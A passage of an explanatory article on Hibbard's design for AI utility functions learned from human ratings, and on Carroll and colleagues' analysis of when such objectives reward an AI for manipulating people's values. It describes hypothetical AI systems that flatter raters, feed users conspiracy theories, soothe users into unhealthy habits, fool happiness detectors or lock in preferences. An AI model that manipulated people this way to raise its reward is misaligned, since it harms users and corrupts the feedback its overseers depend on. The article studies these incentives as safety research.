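# Utility functions built from learned models of human values: keeping them current and removing the incentive to manipulate people

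## How can a machine's goals be built from a learned model of human values?

An artificial intelligence (AI) that acts on its own needs some standard for preferring one action to another. One family of designs takes that standard from people. The machine observes how people behave, talk and judge, and learns a model, called a learned value model, that predicts how they would rate possible outcomes. It then acts to bring about the outcomes with the highest predicted ratings. The approach appeals to researchers because nobody has managed to write down a full list of what people value, but it creates two difficulties. First, the model is never finished, because data are limited and people change their minds, so the machine's goals have to change after it has begun to act on them. Second, the machine's actions can affect the people whose ratings count, so it could manipulate them instead of serving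 them.

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, worked out one such design in mathematical detail, in papers from 2012 and later in a book.

### Agents, histories and utility

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) starts from a standard picture of an agent, meaning anything that acts on its surroundings and receives information back. At each time step, the agent takes an action *a* and receives an observation *o*. The sequence of actions and observations up to time *t* is the history, *h* = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ). A utility function *u* gives every possible history a number, here between 0 and 1, and higher is better.

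The agent seldom knows which outcome an action will have, so it compares actions by expected value. It calculates this by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Hibbard gives the example of a police robot that sees a hitman aim a gun at a victim and can either shoot at the hitman or hold fire. He assumes the following values and probabilities.

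| Hitman | Victim | Value | Probability if the robot shoots | Probability if it holds fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dead | unharmed | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0 |
| wounded | dead | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| wounded | wounded | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| wounded | unharmed | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0 |
| unharmed | dead | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| unharmed | wounded | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| unharmed | unharmed | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Shooting comes to 0.764 and holding fire to 0.36, so the robot shoots. This result depends on the values column, where the victim's safety counts four times as much as the hitman's. If the two men's weights were swapped and the probabilities left unchanged, shooting would drop to 0.341 and holding fire would rise to 0.84, so a robot with the same knowledge of the world would hold fire.

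A real agent faces a long chain of such choices, so it adds up utility over future steps and gives distant steps less weight. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the utility once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a utility of 1 that lies ten steps off counts for about 0.35 today; with γ = 0.99 it counts for about 0.90. Hibbard wants γ close to 1, so that long-term consequences weigh heavily. Written out, the calculation has two lines:

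v(h) = u(h) + γ · maxₐ v(ha)

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

Here *ha* is the history *h* followed by action *a*, *hao* is *ha* followed by observation *o*, and ρ(o | ha) is the probability of that observation. The first line gives the value of a history, assuming the agent takes the best next action. The second line gives the value of an action by averaging over the observations that might follow it. The calculation alternates between the two lines, and the agent takes the action with the highest v(ha).

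Hibbard cites a theorem to defend using one number per history to represent everything people care about. Any preferences can be represented this way if they are complete (of any two outcomes, either one is better or they tie) and transitive (if C beats B and B beats A, then C beats A). Someone whose preferences are not transitive, and who prefers L to K, M to L and K to M, has no favourite among the three, and a machine with the same preferences could not choose among them. Moral rules can also be included, since a designer can lower a history's number for each rule the agent breaks in it. But the theorem does not show how to find the function, and Hibbard concedes in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, his 2012 account of the design, that human values do not meet its conditions.

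### Why the values come from data

It is hard to put the utility function into words. Hibbard imagines a company whose AI runs everybody's electronic companion, and a chief executive who orders it to maximise profits without harming anyone. The order leaves unclear whether driving a hard bargain counts as harm, or whether selling people things they don't need does. Too much generosity could also cause harm, because shareholders would lose their money if the company failed. To settle such cases one at a time, the executive would have to understand the AI's model of society, which by assumption is too complex for any human to understand.

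His solution draws on an analogy with machine translation. Programs that followed translation rules written by expert linguists did poorly, because usage has too many special cases. Programs that learned statistically from large samples of actual usage did better. Perhaps, then, a program can learn values from large samples of human behaviour where rules have failed. Statistical learning has worked very well for translation, but the analogy is shakier when applied to values. A bilingual reader can check a translation, but nobody can check a model of humanity's values in the same way, and an error in it might come to light only after the machine had acted.

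Hibbard cites a survey of the psychology by Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, as evidence that people cannot simply report their values. The survey includes an experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), published in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. Participants saw two photographs of faces, pointed to the one they found more attractive, and then explained their choice with the photograph in hand. On some trials, the experimenters used a card trick to hand them the rejected face instead. Few participants noticed, and those who missed the swap explained a choice they had not made. Some praised the woman's smile when the face they had picked was solemn. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) repeated the trick with the taste of jam and the smell of tea. People detected no more than a third of the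 swaps overall, and no more than half even for pairs as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

These experiments involve small, quick choices, and the results bear more on the reasons people give than on the choices themselves. They are a good argument against asking people to write their values down, but they also raise a problem for Hibbard's own alternative, which relies on asking people for ratings. A person who will defend a face he rejected a moment ago may well give an unreliable rating too. Hibbard replies that averaging over many people filters out individual inconsistency. This works for errors that point in different directions, but not for a bias that everyone shares.

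Muehlhauser and Helm also object to learning ethics from examples at all. They retell a possibly apocryphal story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks among trees. The network did well at first but failed on new pictures. The photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. A value model could similarly learn a coincidental pattern in its examples. The danger grows with the machine's power, since a powerful machine can create situations unlike any in its data.

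There is also a circular problem, because learning human values accurately takes a powerful AI, and a powerful AI is safe only if it already has good values. Hibbard's answer uses an idea he first developed for a different problem.

### Utility computed from a model

In reinforcement learning, a common way to train an agent, the agent receives a reward with each observation and acts to collect as much reward as it can. The AI theorists Ring and Orseau argued that if such an agent had a "delusion box", a device that overwrites the agent's observations, it would use the box to show itself perfect rewards forever, whatever was happening outside.

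Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed to compute utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history, and then applies the utility function to the state of affairs in that model. This is what "model-based" means. His homely example is his dogs. They are out of sight, he cannot hear them, and he concludes that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. His concern is for the dogs, whose condition he infers, and he would gain nothing from a false picture of contented dogs. In symbols:

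u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

where *q* is the learned model, *z* is one possible course of events inside it, and the sum runs over every *z* that fits the history. Suppose that a designer wants a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 that he is healthy, the history scores 0.9. The designer has to specify "John Smith" and "healthy" before any model exists, and the agent must then find something in its learned model that matches. If nothing matches, the agent fails or has to go on searching.

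An agent of this kind does better by continuing to observe. In the first of Hibbard's two toy environments, the agent scores by matching a hidden variable, and it succeeds on 99 per cent of steps with real observations and on 50 per cent with faked ones. Hibbard gives no general proof, and his examples depend on the world being partly random, because an agent that had fully learned a deterministic world would lose nothing if it stopped observing.

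Errors in the model carry over into the utility function built from it. In Hibbard's example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair. Even without such serious errors, the model is only approximate, because the agent has seen a limited history and has limited computing power. What the agent computes from the model is approximate too, since the full sums over possible histories exceed the computing resources of the universe and a working version would have to sample them. The agent should therefore recompute both its model and its utility function as its history and computing power grow, even though the function it is currently maximising may give it a reason to prevent the change.

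### One agent to learn and another to act

Hibbard splits the work between two agents to avoid the circular dependency between power and good values. The learning agent only builds a model. For each program *q* that could have produced the history so far, it multiplies the probability that *q* would generate that history by a prior probability that favours short programs. It then selects the program with the highest product.

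Learning an accurate model of people requires data on how they respond to an AI's actions, but the learning agent must not act. Many surrogate agents therefore act in its place. Each surrogate converses with only one human and with no other surrogates, so that none can form a picture of society as a whole. The learning agent observes these conversations, along with people's interactions with one another and with physical objects, for a period the designers choose, and then reports its model.

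Hibbard proves that the learning agent will report the model accurately and do nothing else. The quantity the agent maximises depends only on the candidate program and the past history, which is complete before the report goes out, so the agent cannot raise it by manipulating the report. The agent also makes no predictions about what people will do with the model. Hibbard admits that the result may look obvious. The larger assumption concerns the surrogates, which he describes in 2012 as safe, human-level AI agents. As described, the scheme needs many safe, human-level AIs before it can begin to work out what a safe AI should value. It also requires observing everybody very closely. Hibbard calls the design "very intrusive" and suggests a contract in which people consent to it in exchange for having their values count.

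### Ratings by modelled people

The acting agent receives the finished model and a list of the people alive at that moment. To evaluate a possible future, it runs the model forward and asks each modelled person, in ordinary language, to rate that future from 0 to 1. The model contains chance, so a person's answer can vary between runs, and the agent averages each person's answers, weighting them by the probability of each run. Modelled parents or guardians answer for small children. Anyone the model predicts will be dead when the question is asked counts as 0. If the agent dropped the dead from the list instead, it could raise its score by letting dissatisfied people die.

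Unlike a written statement of values, this approach has the modelled person judge an enormous number of concrete histories, one at a time. Nobody has to understand how the model produces human behaviour, because the model's answers only have to match those the person would give.

The simplest way to combine the answers is to average them:

u(future) = (1/N) Σ r_d

where *r_d* is the rating by person *d* and N is the number of people. An average treats a gain of 0.1 alike whether it goes to a contented person or a miserable one. Hibbard considers the opposite extreme, which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls, and which scores a future by its lowest rating alone. He finds it unworkable. Someone inconsolable who rates every future at 0 would hold the score at 0 whatever the agent did. (Under an average the same person has no influence, because constant ratings cannot change which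 future comes out ahead.) He also doubts that any society would accept a machine that helped only its least contented members.

His compromise is to pass each rating through a concave function *f*, one that rises but ever less steeply, before taking the average:

u(future) = (1/N) Σ f(r_d)

One person might rate a future 0.9 and another rate it 0.1, while both rate a second future 0.48. The first future has the higher plain average, 0.50 to 0.48. If each rating r is first transformed by f(r) = log₂(1 + r), which has the right shape, the second future has the higher average, about 0.57 to 0.53. Hibbard compares the effect to progressive taxation. How strongly it favours the worst off depends on the function, and he leaves that choice open.

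### Two dates and a future

In the version so far, the modelled person who rates a future is living in it. That gives the agent a way to raise its score by changing the person and leaving the person's circumstances alone. Hibbard therefore separates the time of the judge from the time of what is under judgement, in a utility function with three arguments:

u(hₘ, hₓ, h′)

The first argument, hₘ, is the history from which the agent learned its model of the world and its people. The end of that history is the date of the model. The second, hₓ, sets the date of the values, meaning the time at which people's values are used to judge a future. The third, h′, is the possible future that they judge. The function can be read as u(date of the model, date of the values, future).

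To compute it, the agent runs two copies of the model. One represents the world at the end of the future h′, and the other contains the modelled person as of hₓ. This person explores the first copy through an interactive display of sights and sounds, choosing what to examine, and then gives a number. The person can judge h′ even if it does not follow from their own present.

Suppose that the agent learned its model in 2030 and is evaluating a possible 2050.

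| Form | Date of the model | Date of the values | Who rates life in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u(hₘ, h′, h′) | 2030 | 2050 | people as the model predicts they will be in 2050 |
| u(hₘ, hₘ, h′) | 2030 | 2030 | people as they are in 2030 |
| u(hₘ, hₓ, h′) | 2030 | 2040, for example | people as the model predicts they will be in 2040 |

Hibbard's acting agent uses the form in the second row. He keeps the general form because his later design for an agent that models itself needs the two dates to differ. Either date can change. If the agent relearns its model in 2035, hₘ moves to 2035, and under the second form the date of the values moves with it.

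### The present-day case

Nobody has built Hibbard's agents. The closest thing in current practice is the reward model, which developers use to train language models. They collect people's ratings of replies, or their choices between pairs of replies, and train a model to predict those judgements. Then they train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. As in Hibbard's design, one system learns to predict how people would rate something, and another acts to get a high predicted rating.

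However, a rater typically judges something much smaller, a reply or a conversation, and has to guess at its consequences, whereas Hibbard's modelled people look at the consequences themselves. The two dates are also the same, because one batch of data determines what the reward model has learned, whose values it reflects, and when those values were held. A reward model trained on last year's comparisons continues to reflect last year's judgements until developers collect new ones.

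### Imagined futures and unequal scales

A modelled person from 2030 rates 2050 by looking at it, without living there. Hibbard grants that visualising a future is less accurate than experiencing it, but argues that people in the aggregate will still give low ratings to the catastrophes they see. In 2012 Hibbard had gone further, arguing that the agent will not cause human extinction as a side effect of its plans, because every sane person gives extinction nearly the lowest possible value and the utility function will therefore do the same. That argument is reasonable as long as the model is accurate, but it helps much less with futures that look different to the people living in them. Examples are a comfortable life in which people have slowly lost the habit of deciding things for themselves, or an odd-looking one that suits everybody who grew up in it. The display would reveal little about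 either, because it covers only a short stretch of time at the end of the future being rated.

The other weakness is that the method adds up different people's ratings, which Hibbard says has no rigorous basis. Muehlhauser and Helm list comparing ratings between people among the open problems for any machine that weighs consequences. Hibbard falls back on limiting each rating to between 0 and 1, which he likens to one person, one vote. He sees the alternative as using one person's values, which would make that person a dictator.

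People can have unequal influence even when their ratings have the same limits. If Ada rates two futures at 0.6 and 0.4, and Ben rates them at 0.1 and 0.9, the second future wins, with an average of 0.65 against 0.35. But Ada may avoid extreme numbers and use 0.6 and 0.4 to mean "wonderful" and "dreadful". If she had used 1 and 0 instead, the first future would have won by 0.55 to 0.45. Her ratings don't show whether she cares less than Ben or only rates more cautiously. The concave function adds to the problem because it gives extra weight to improvements for anyone whose ratings are low, and low ratings can come from either a hard life or a habit of rating everything low.

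## Why would such a machine gain by changing people's values?

If the people of 2050 rate life in 2050, as in the form u(hₘ, h′, h′) of Hibbard's utility function, the agent can raise its score either by giving them more of what they value or by getting them to value what they already have. Suppose the model predicts that a city's residents will rate 2050 at 0.5 if the agent does nothing, at 0.7 if it builds them better hospitals, and at 0.8 if it spends twenty years persuading them to expect less of their health. The agent will choose persuasion because it has the highest predicted rating and the function doesn't account for how the residents came to hold their views.

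Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an everyday example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice has health problems, and she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Training rewarded the assistant for her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging good habits. So it soothes her and supports her routine of unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though she might have found this outcome horrifying when she made her original request.

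### How the worry developed

In *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), Marcus Hutter described an idealised agent that maximises reward, and noted that a sufficiently intelligent agent with human teachers could increase its rewards by manipulating or threatening them. He regarded this as a problem with any intelligence superior to ours rather than a fault in his own design. Daniel Dewey was more concerned. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), he argued that a reward-maximising agent's goal is reward, and that it will serve its designers' goals only as long as doing so is the best way to get reward.

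Hibbard's first proposal had a related flaw. In 2001, he suggested that developers train a simple system to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, as Soares recounts in *The Value Learning Problem* (2015). A more intelligent machine would then take the actions it predicted would produce the most happiness, as measured by that system. Soares points out that the machine would do best by making vast numbers of cheap animatronic figures that the system would classify as happy. Hibbard acknowledged the flaw in 2012.

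The animatronic figures fool a detector without changing people's values, so this isn't yet the failure that Hutter described, but the obvious fixes lead towards it. If the designers require the emotions to come from real humans, the machine can drug people. If the designers then forbid drugs, it can manipulate the pleasure centres of people's brains. Each new rule blocks one way of getting a high count of happy faces, but the machine keeps looking for others.

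Soares explains the pattern with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that when an objective depends on only some features of a situation, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values. Hibbard's 2001 objective did not specify the size or moral worth of whatever was smiling, so an optimiser could change both. Similarly, if an objective counts only the ratings people give at the end, an optimiser can change their values, which directly affect those ratings.

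In his later book, Hibbard calls this problem "corrupting the reward generator", where the generator is the person whose judgements supply the reward. His remedy is to judge by people's present values, but this brings its own difficulties.

### A model in which the person changes too

To say exactly when an agent gains from changing someone, one needs a model in which people can change. The usual mathematical model for reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has states of the world, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a single reward function that never changes. Carroll and colleagues extend it to what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which has five parts:

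- S, the possible states of the outside world.
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person.
- A, the actions open to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action *a* takes the world from *s* to *s′* and the person from *θ* to *θ′*.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that a person in cognitive state *θ* assigns to that step.

A cognitive state includes moods, beliefs, preferences and anything else that affects how the person rates things. The category is broad because current methods of learning rewards can't separate these influences. If someone clicks on a misleading headline, these methods record that they like misleading headlines. In practice, R_θ is whatever function the best available method would learn from the person in that state.

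The person who rates a step can differ from the person who lives through it. Someone thinking clearly today can say how bad it would be to become a contented victim of manipulation, even though the victim would rate the same events highly. The five parts therefore don't determine what the AI should maximise. A designer must also choose a utility function over histories, which in this model include the person's cognitive state at every step. That choice determines whose rating counts at each step.

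A single reward function can take the person's cognitive state into account as one more fact about the world, but the designer still has to decide which cognitive state to use when rating each step. The most natural choice is to rate each moment by the person's state at that moment, but this has serious problems.

The model also makes it possible to define influence. A policy is a rule that selects an action in every situation, and the inaction policy always selects "do nothing". Under the inaction policy, the person's cognitive states follow some distribution of paths over time, which Carroll and colleagues call the natural reward evolution. A policy π influences the person if it produces a different distribution:

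P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction)

An objective creates an influence incentive if this inequality holds for every policy that is optimal under it. If at least one optimal policy leaves the natural path unchanged, there is no incentive in this sense. The definition requires a clear meaning for "do nothing", and real systems don't always have one.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the definition with Bob, who starts out with no interest in conspiracy theories. At every step the AI can either expose him to them or do nothing. Exposure puts Bob in the "influenced" state, in which he is a conspiracy theorist. If the AI does nothing, he returns to, or stays in, his natural state. His ratings depend on his state:

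| Bob's state | Rating of exposure | Rating of inaction |
|---|---|---|
| natural | −100 | 10 |
| influenced | 100 | −100 |

No policy is best by the standards of both natural Bob and influenced Bob. Natural Bob wants the AI never to show him such material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob wants the AI always to show it to him, even if he stopped being one.

Suppose the AI adds up Bob's ratings, each given from the state he is in when the AI acts. Bob is in his natural state at the first exposure and rates it −100. By the time of the second, he has been influenced and rates it 100, which brings the total to 0. Two steps of inaction would have totaled 20, so influence is still the worse choice at this point. The third exposure brings the total to 100, compared with 30 for inaction, and the gap grows by 90 with each later step.

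The AI also has no reason to stop influencing Bob once he has converted. If it stopped, it would immediately lose 100, because influenced Bob hates being left alone, and from then on it would get 10 a step instead of 100.

The same three exposures are worth −300 by natural Bob's standards. The calculation doesn't use that number after the first step, because by then no one in natural Bob's state is left to give a rating.

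### Three ways to choose the judge

Adding up ratings as the person gives them is the **real-time** objective. With H as the number of steps, the horizon, it maximises the expected value of

Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to H − 1.

This objective rewards the AI for satisfying whoever is present at each moment. That is appealing because that person is the one having the experience. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to this objective, because their reward is usually a click or other engagement from users in whatever state they are in at the time.

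The **final** objective replaces θₜ with θ_H, so that the person as they are at the end rates every step. This gives the AI even more freedom than the real-time objective because it ignores the objections of earlier selves entirely, though one might defend it on the grounds that people often understand events better in hindsight. A single exposure converts Bob, who then looks back on it and rates it 100, so the AI gains immediately from influencing him. Of these objectives, this one is closest to the form of Hibbard's function in which the people of 2050 rate 2050.

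| Steps | Real-time: always expose | Real-time: never expose | Final: always expose | Final: never expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 | 300 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 | 400 | 40 |

The **myopic** objective counts only the present step, as rated by the person's present state. It is meant to remove the gain from changing the person by having the AI ignore the future. This works for natural Bob, since −100 is worse than 10. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI meets him, the myopic choice is to keep feeding him conspiracies.

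It isn't always clear which objective a real system has. Training a language model with a reward model resembles the final objective if each token (a word or part of a word) counts as a step, because the rater judges the whole reply from the state of mind that reading it has produced. It resembles the myopic objective if each reply counts as a step. Carroll and colleagues admit that the token-by-token interpretation is a stretch, because it treats every token as a possible influence on the rater and assumes that raters return to the same starting state before each new reply. Under either interpretation, flattering the rater or hiding inconvenient information can raise the score.

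### Is the real-time objective so bad?

A defender of the real-time objective could accept the result and argue that if Bob really gets 100 out of each exposure once he has converted, perhaps the AI should convert him. Carroll and colleagues reply that this defence needs two disputed assumptions: that one can add up how well things go for a person moment by moment, and that ratings from a person's different selves are on the same scale. The second assumption raises the problem of Ada and Ben within one person, since converted Bob may be happier than natural Bob or may just use bigger numbers.

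Another of their examples is harder to accept. The AI again chooses between influence and inaction, with the same effects on the person's state as in Bob's case. In the original state, the person rates inaction 5 and influence 0. In the influenced state, the person rates inaction 25 and influence 20. Over three steps, constant inaction earns only 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, the highest total available. The AI therefore influences the person, who prefers inaction in both states, because the ratings are higher in the influenced state.

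Carroll and colleagues grant that someone could favor the higher total, but they would follow the judgment both selves agree on. That seems right unless there is evidence that the two selves' ratings are on the same scale.

The defender can also object that, if conversion is so terrible, natural Bob should rate it below −100, and lower still when many steps lie ahead. But influenced Bob could then raise his own ratings, and natural Bob would have to lower his again, without end. A single change would only delay the incentive. If natural Bob rated exposure at −1,000 and everything else stayed the same, the machine would begin to gain from influencing him at the thirteenth step instead of the third.

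### Why a long enough horizon favours influence

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this in their Theorem 1, for worlds with a finite number of states and actions and no randomness. The person has two possible cognitive states and starts in the first. They move to the second only if the AI takes a particular influencing action in a situation it can reach, and they can't move back.

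The theorem compares the long-run average reward per step that some policy can earn after the person has changed with the best average that any policy can earn without ever changing the person. If the first is higher by some fixed margin, the real-time objective creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough.

The proof compares a fixed loss with a growing gain. Consider a policy that goes straight to the situation in which it can influence the person, changes the person, and then receives the higher average reward. The reward it loses on the way is fixed, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows, and the policy's long-run average is the same as if the person had been in the changed state from the beginning. It therefore overtakes any given policy that leaves the person alone, and after that its lead in total reward grows with the horizon. Because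 the proof treats the policies that leave the person alone as a finite set, there is some horizon by which this policy has overtaken all of them, and beyond that horizon none of them can be optimal.

The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case, because he recovers if the AI stops, but the arithmetic is the same. The first exposure puts the AI 110 behind inaction and each later one gains 90, so the AI is 20 behind after two exposures and 70 ahead after three.

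The theorem applies to both welcome and unwelcome changes. For example, a tutor meets the same condition if a pupil comes to love algebra and gives better ratings from then on. The theorem applies only where the higher average exists, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does for real people and real products.

### Longer and shorter horizons

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether designers should keep horizons short to discourage influence. Some recommended short-sighted systems, others described influence that benefits a system within a single step, and one suggested that a longer horizon could remove certain incentives. Carroll and colleagues show that all of them could be right, because the horizon affects influence in several ways.

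A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes ten steps to win someone's trust and then exploit it, an agent that trains on five-step episodes can't complete the plan, so training can't reinforce it. Shortening the horizon removes this kind of influence, but it also removes any benefit that takes as long to produce, such as teaching someone a difficult idea.

A longer horizon also leaves more time for the gains from influence to exceed the losses. The AI can convert Bob in a single step, but under the real-time objective it has no reason to do so unless there are at least three steps in which to collect the rewards.

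But a system with a longer horizon can account for later losses that a short-sighted one ignores. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender can show a user either ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait gets more engagement now but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait every time it meets a user who still trusts it. A system that repeatedly plans further ahead takes the lost trust into account and chooses news. If the interaction has a fixed end, though, even the far-sighted system shows clickbait at the last step, because there is no later reward left to lose. Carroll and colleagues cite a 2019 talk about YouTube's recommender, in which avoiding clickbait was one reason for trying longer horizons.

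So shortening or lengthening the horizon can remove one kind of influence and introduce another. For example, a recommender with a longer horizon may plan far enough ahead to avoid clickbait, but also far enough ahead to gain from making its users addicted.

The incentive for even a single kind of influence can appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one of the paper's constructed cases, inaction earns a reward of 1 per step. Influence earns −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero.

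| Horizon | Influence | Inaction | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 | inaction |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | influence |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | influence |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | inaction |

A designer who tested this system at horizons of 5 and 16 would find no problem at either, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the horizons in between were safe. The paper also gives a more contrived example in which influence is optimal at all odd horizons and no even ones.

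Another problem with relying on short horizons is that a system can be less short-sighted than it looks. Around 2016, YouTube chose each video according to how much watching it predicted for the rest of the session. The system chose one video at a time, but the predicted watch time depended on everything that came afterward, including its own later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly deploying such a system and retraining its predictions on the resulting data amounts to a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. If the predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the policy that a system planning over the whole session would choose. They add that the effect may be weaker in practice because accurate predictions are hard to get, users and content keep changing, and real recommenders filter and reorder their results.

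### What the argument assumes

Here, an objective creates an "incentive" to influence people if, in a given environment, the policies that score best are ones that change people. This doesn't require the AI to have malice or even a plan. The definition also covers pure side effects. Carroll and colleagues imagine an objective that rewards an AI only for acting as randomly as possible. If random actions happen to shift people's preferences, the objective creates an influence incentive, although the AI gains nothing from the shift itself. Other researchers use the word only when control over people's preferences would itself raise the score, which is also true in Bob's case.

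A search process can find a trick without representing it as one. Soares describes an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002) in which a simple evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillating circuit. Its design used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. The algorithm kept whatever scored well, and training that keeps whatever earns high ratings could produce flattery in the same way.

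The argument assumes that people are open to influence. If a person's values would develop the same way whatever the AI did, no objective could give the AI an incentive to influence them. This is the easiest assumption to accept, since advertising, political campaigning, education and therapy all depend on it.

The argument also assumes that the optimiser can find ways to influence people. Hibbard compares a self-driving car with the AI behind everybody's electronic companion. The car's model of the world contains roads and pedestrians and can't represent any action that manipulates humanity. The companion AI would learn in detail how individuals influence one another, so it could plan a campaign of persuasion in advance. A detailed model of society isn't always necessary, though. The clickbait recommender only has to try misleading headlines and record the clicks. Slow and subtle influence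 is harder to discover this way, and Carroll and colleagues say it is still an open empirical question whether today's recommenders find harmful strategies of that kind. Their examples prove that such cases are possible but don't show how common they are.

Finally, the gain from influencing someone has to exceed the loss, as measured by the objective. If influenced Bob gave −100 to everything, converting him would not be worthwhile under the real-time objective, however long the horizon. Many ways of changing people would probably fail this test, since a person who has been bullied or deceived may well become harder to please. This is only limited reassurance if the optimiser is powerful, because it can search through a great many possible changes and needs to find only one that passes.

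## What happens if the future is judged by people's present values?

Hibbard's first remedy is to have today's people rate the future. The form u(hₘ, hₘ, h′) uses people's present values, so nothing the agent later does to people can change the ratings that count. In the city example, the residents of 2050 would rate the future with twenty years of persuasion above the one with better hospitals, but the residents of 2030 have not yet been persuaded. If they rate a sicker city whose people have stopped minding at 0.4 and the city with better hospitals at 0.7, the agent builds the hospitals.

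### Asking someone from 2030 about 2050

To get one of these ratings, the agent lets its model of a 2030 resident, Rosa, explore a simulated 2050 through the interactive display. It uses her responses to select which sights and sounds from the simulation to present next, and continues until she gives a number. The agent's records don't show Rosa's exact state of mind in 2030, so it averages her ratings over the states of mind consistent with those records, weighting each by its probability.

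Hibbard thinks an immersive display could reveal a lot about people's health, freedom and happiness. He uses it partly because he doesn't know how to get values out of the model except by communicating with the people in it.

### Who is on the list

The agent could also raise its score by creating people who are easy to please. If a thousand people rate a future at 0.5 and the agent adds nine thousand who rate everything at 1, the average rises to 0.95, though nobody in the original thousand is better off. Hibbard therefore fixes the list of people as well as the date. The designers can list everyone alive when the acting agent starts work, and only those people's ratings count.

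Some of the people whose values are used to judge the future will die while the agent is running, so Hibbard scores the dead 0. Suppose two people rate a future at 0.9 and 0.1, for an average of 0.5. If the person who gave the 0.1 rating died, dropping them from the list would raise the average to 0.9, while scoring them 0 would lower it to 0.45.

This rule applies to people whom the model predicts will be dead at the date of the values. When that date is the present, everyone still living is protected against a future in which the agent kills them, because they can rate that future badly now. The rule also covers people who have died since the designers made the list, but a constant 0 for them can't change which future ranks highest. The zero matters when the values are taken from a later date.

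Hibbard considers removing people only after they have actually died, just before the agent works out its next action. He thinks this wouldn't give the agent a reason to kill anyone, but it would change the sum the agent had been trying to maximise, and he prefers to avoid that inconsistency.

A fixed list of people would leave out every child born after the agent started. Hibbard suggests that the people on the list at each step decide, by consensus, who counts as human at the next. He wants this to let in beings created by novel means, if they deserve to have their values represented. It would also stop the agent from adding contented people on its own authority. But because the people on each list choose the next one, an early mistake could last a long time. Hibbard points out in another context that slavery persisted in the United States for most of a century after its constitution established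 a democracy, and a consensus of citizens in 1800 might have left many people off the list.

### Lock-in

Carroll and colleagues study the same idea as the initial-reward objective. The person's cognitive state at the start, θ₀, rates every step:

Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to H − 1.

Carroll and colleagues show that an AI with this objective can still have a reason to influence people, even though later changes in a person don't alter the objective.

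Judging the future by present values works for Bob if he has no interest in conspiracy theories when the AI learns his ratings. The AI uses natural Bob's ratings for every step, so it leaves him alone at every horizon, which it did not do under the real-time objective. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his ratings, the AI keeps exposing him to conspiracy theories. If he somehow returns to his natural state, the AI exposes him again, because the objective still counts the exposure as 100 even though he would now rate it at −100.

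A more realistic case is a therapy chatbot. Its developers train a reward model on what a user, Charlie, likes at the start, then keep that model fixed while they train the chatbot on long simulated conversations. If Charlie initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have come to question them without the chatbot.

In these examples, the AI disregards or reverses a change of mind, but it can also have a reason to prevent one. Carroll and colleagues describe a game in which a human and a robot cook soup together. Each finished dish earns 25 points, and the human also gets up to one point of enjoyment for putting an onion in a pot or delivering a plate, depending on which job they prefer. Doing a job makes them like it more. At first the human cares only about plates. They wander into a corner, find onions, and could easily drop one into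 a pot on the way back, which would raise the score. But a single onion would leave them liking both jobs equally, and they would then deliver fewer plates. The human originally gets no enjoyment from adding onions, so a robot that judges by those original preferences does best by blocking the way to the pot.

Toby Ord and William MacAskill have discussed lock-in across whole societies, whereas Carroll and colleagues consider it in one person who interacts with an AI over time. Hibbard's agent could produce either kind of lock-in, because it would serve everybody on its list for as long as it ran.

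### Derek becomes a poet

An AI that optimizes the initial-reward objective can also push someone away from the values it is serving. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will come to dislike that life.

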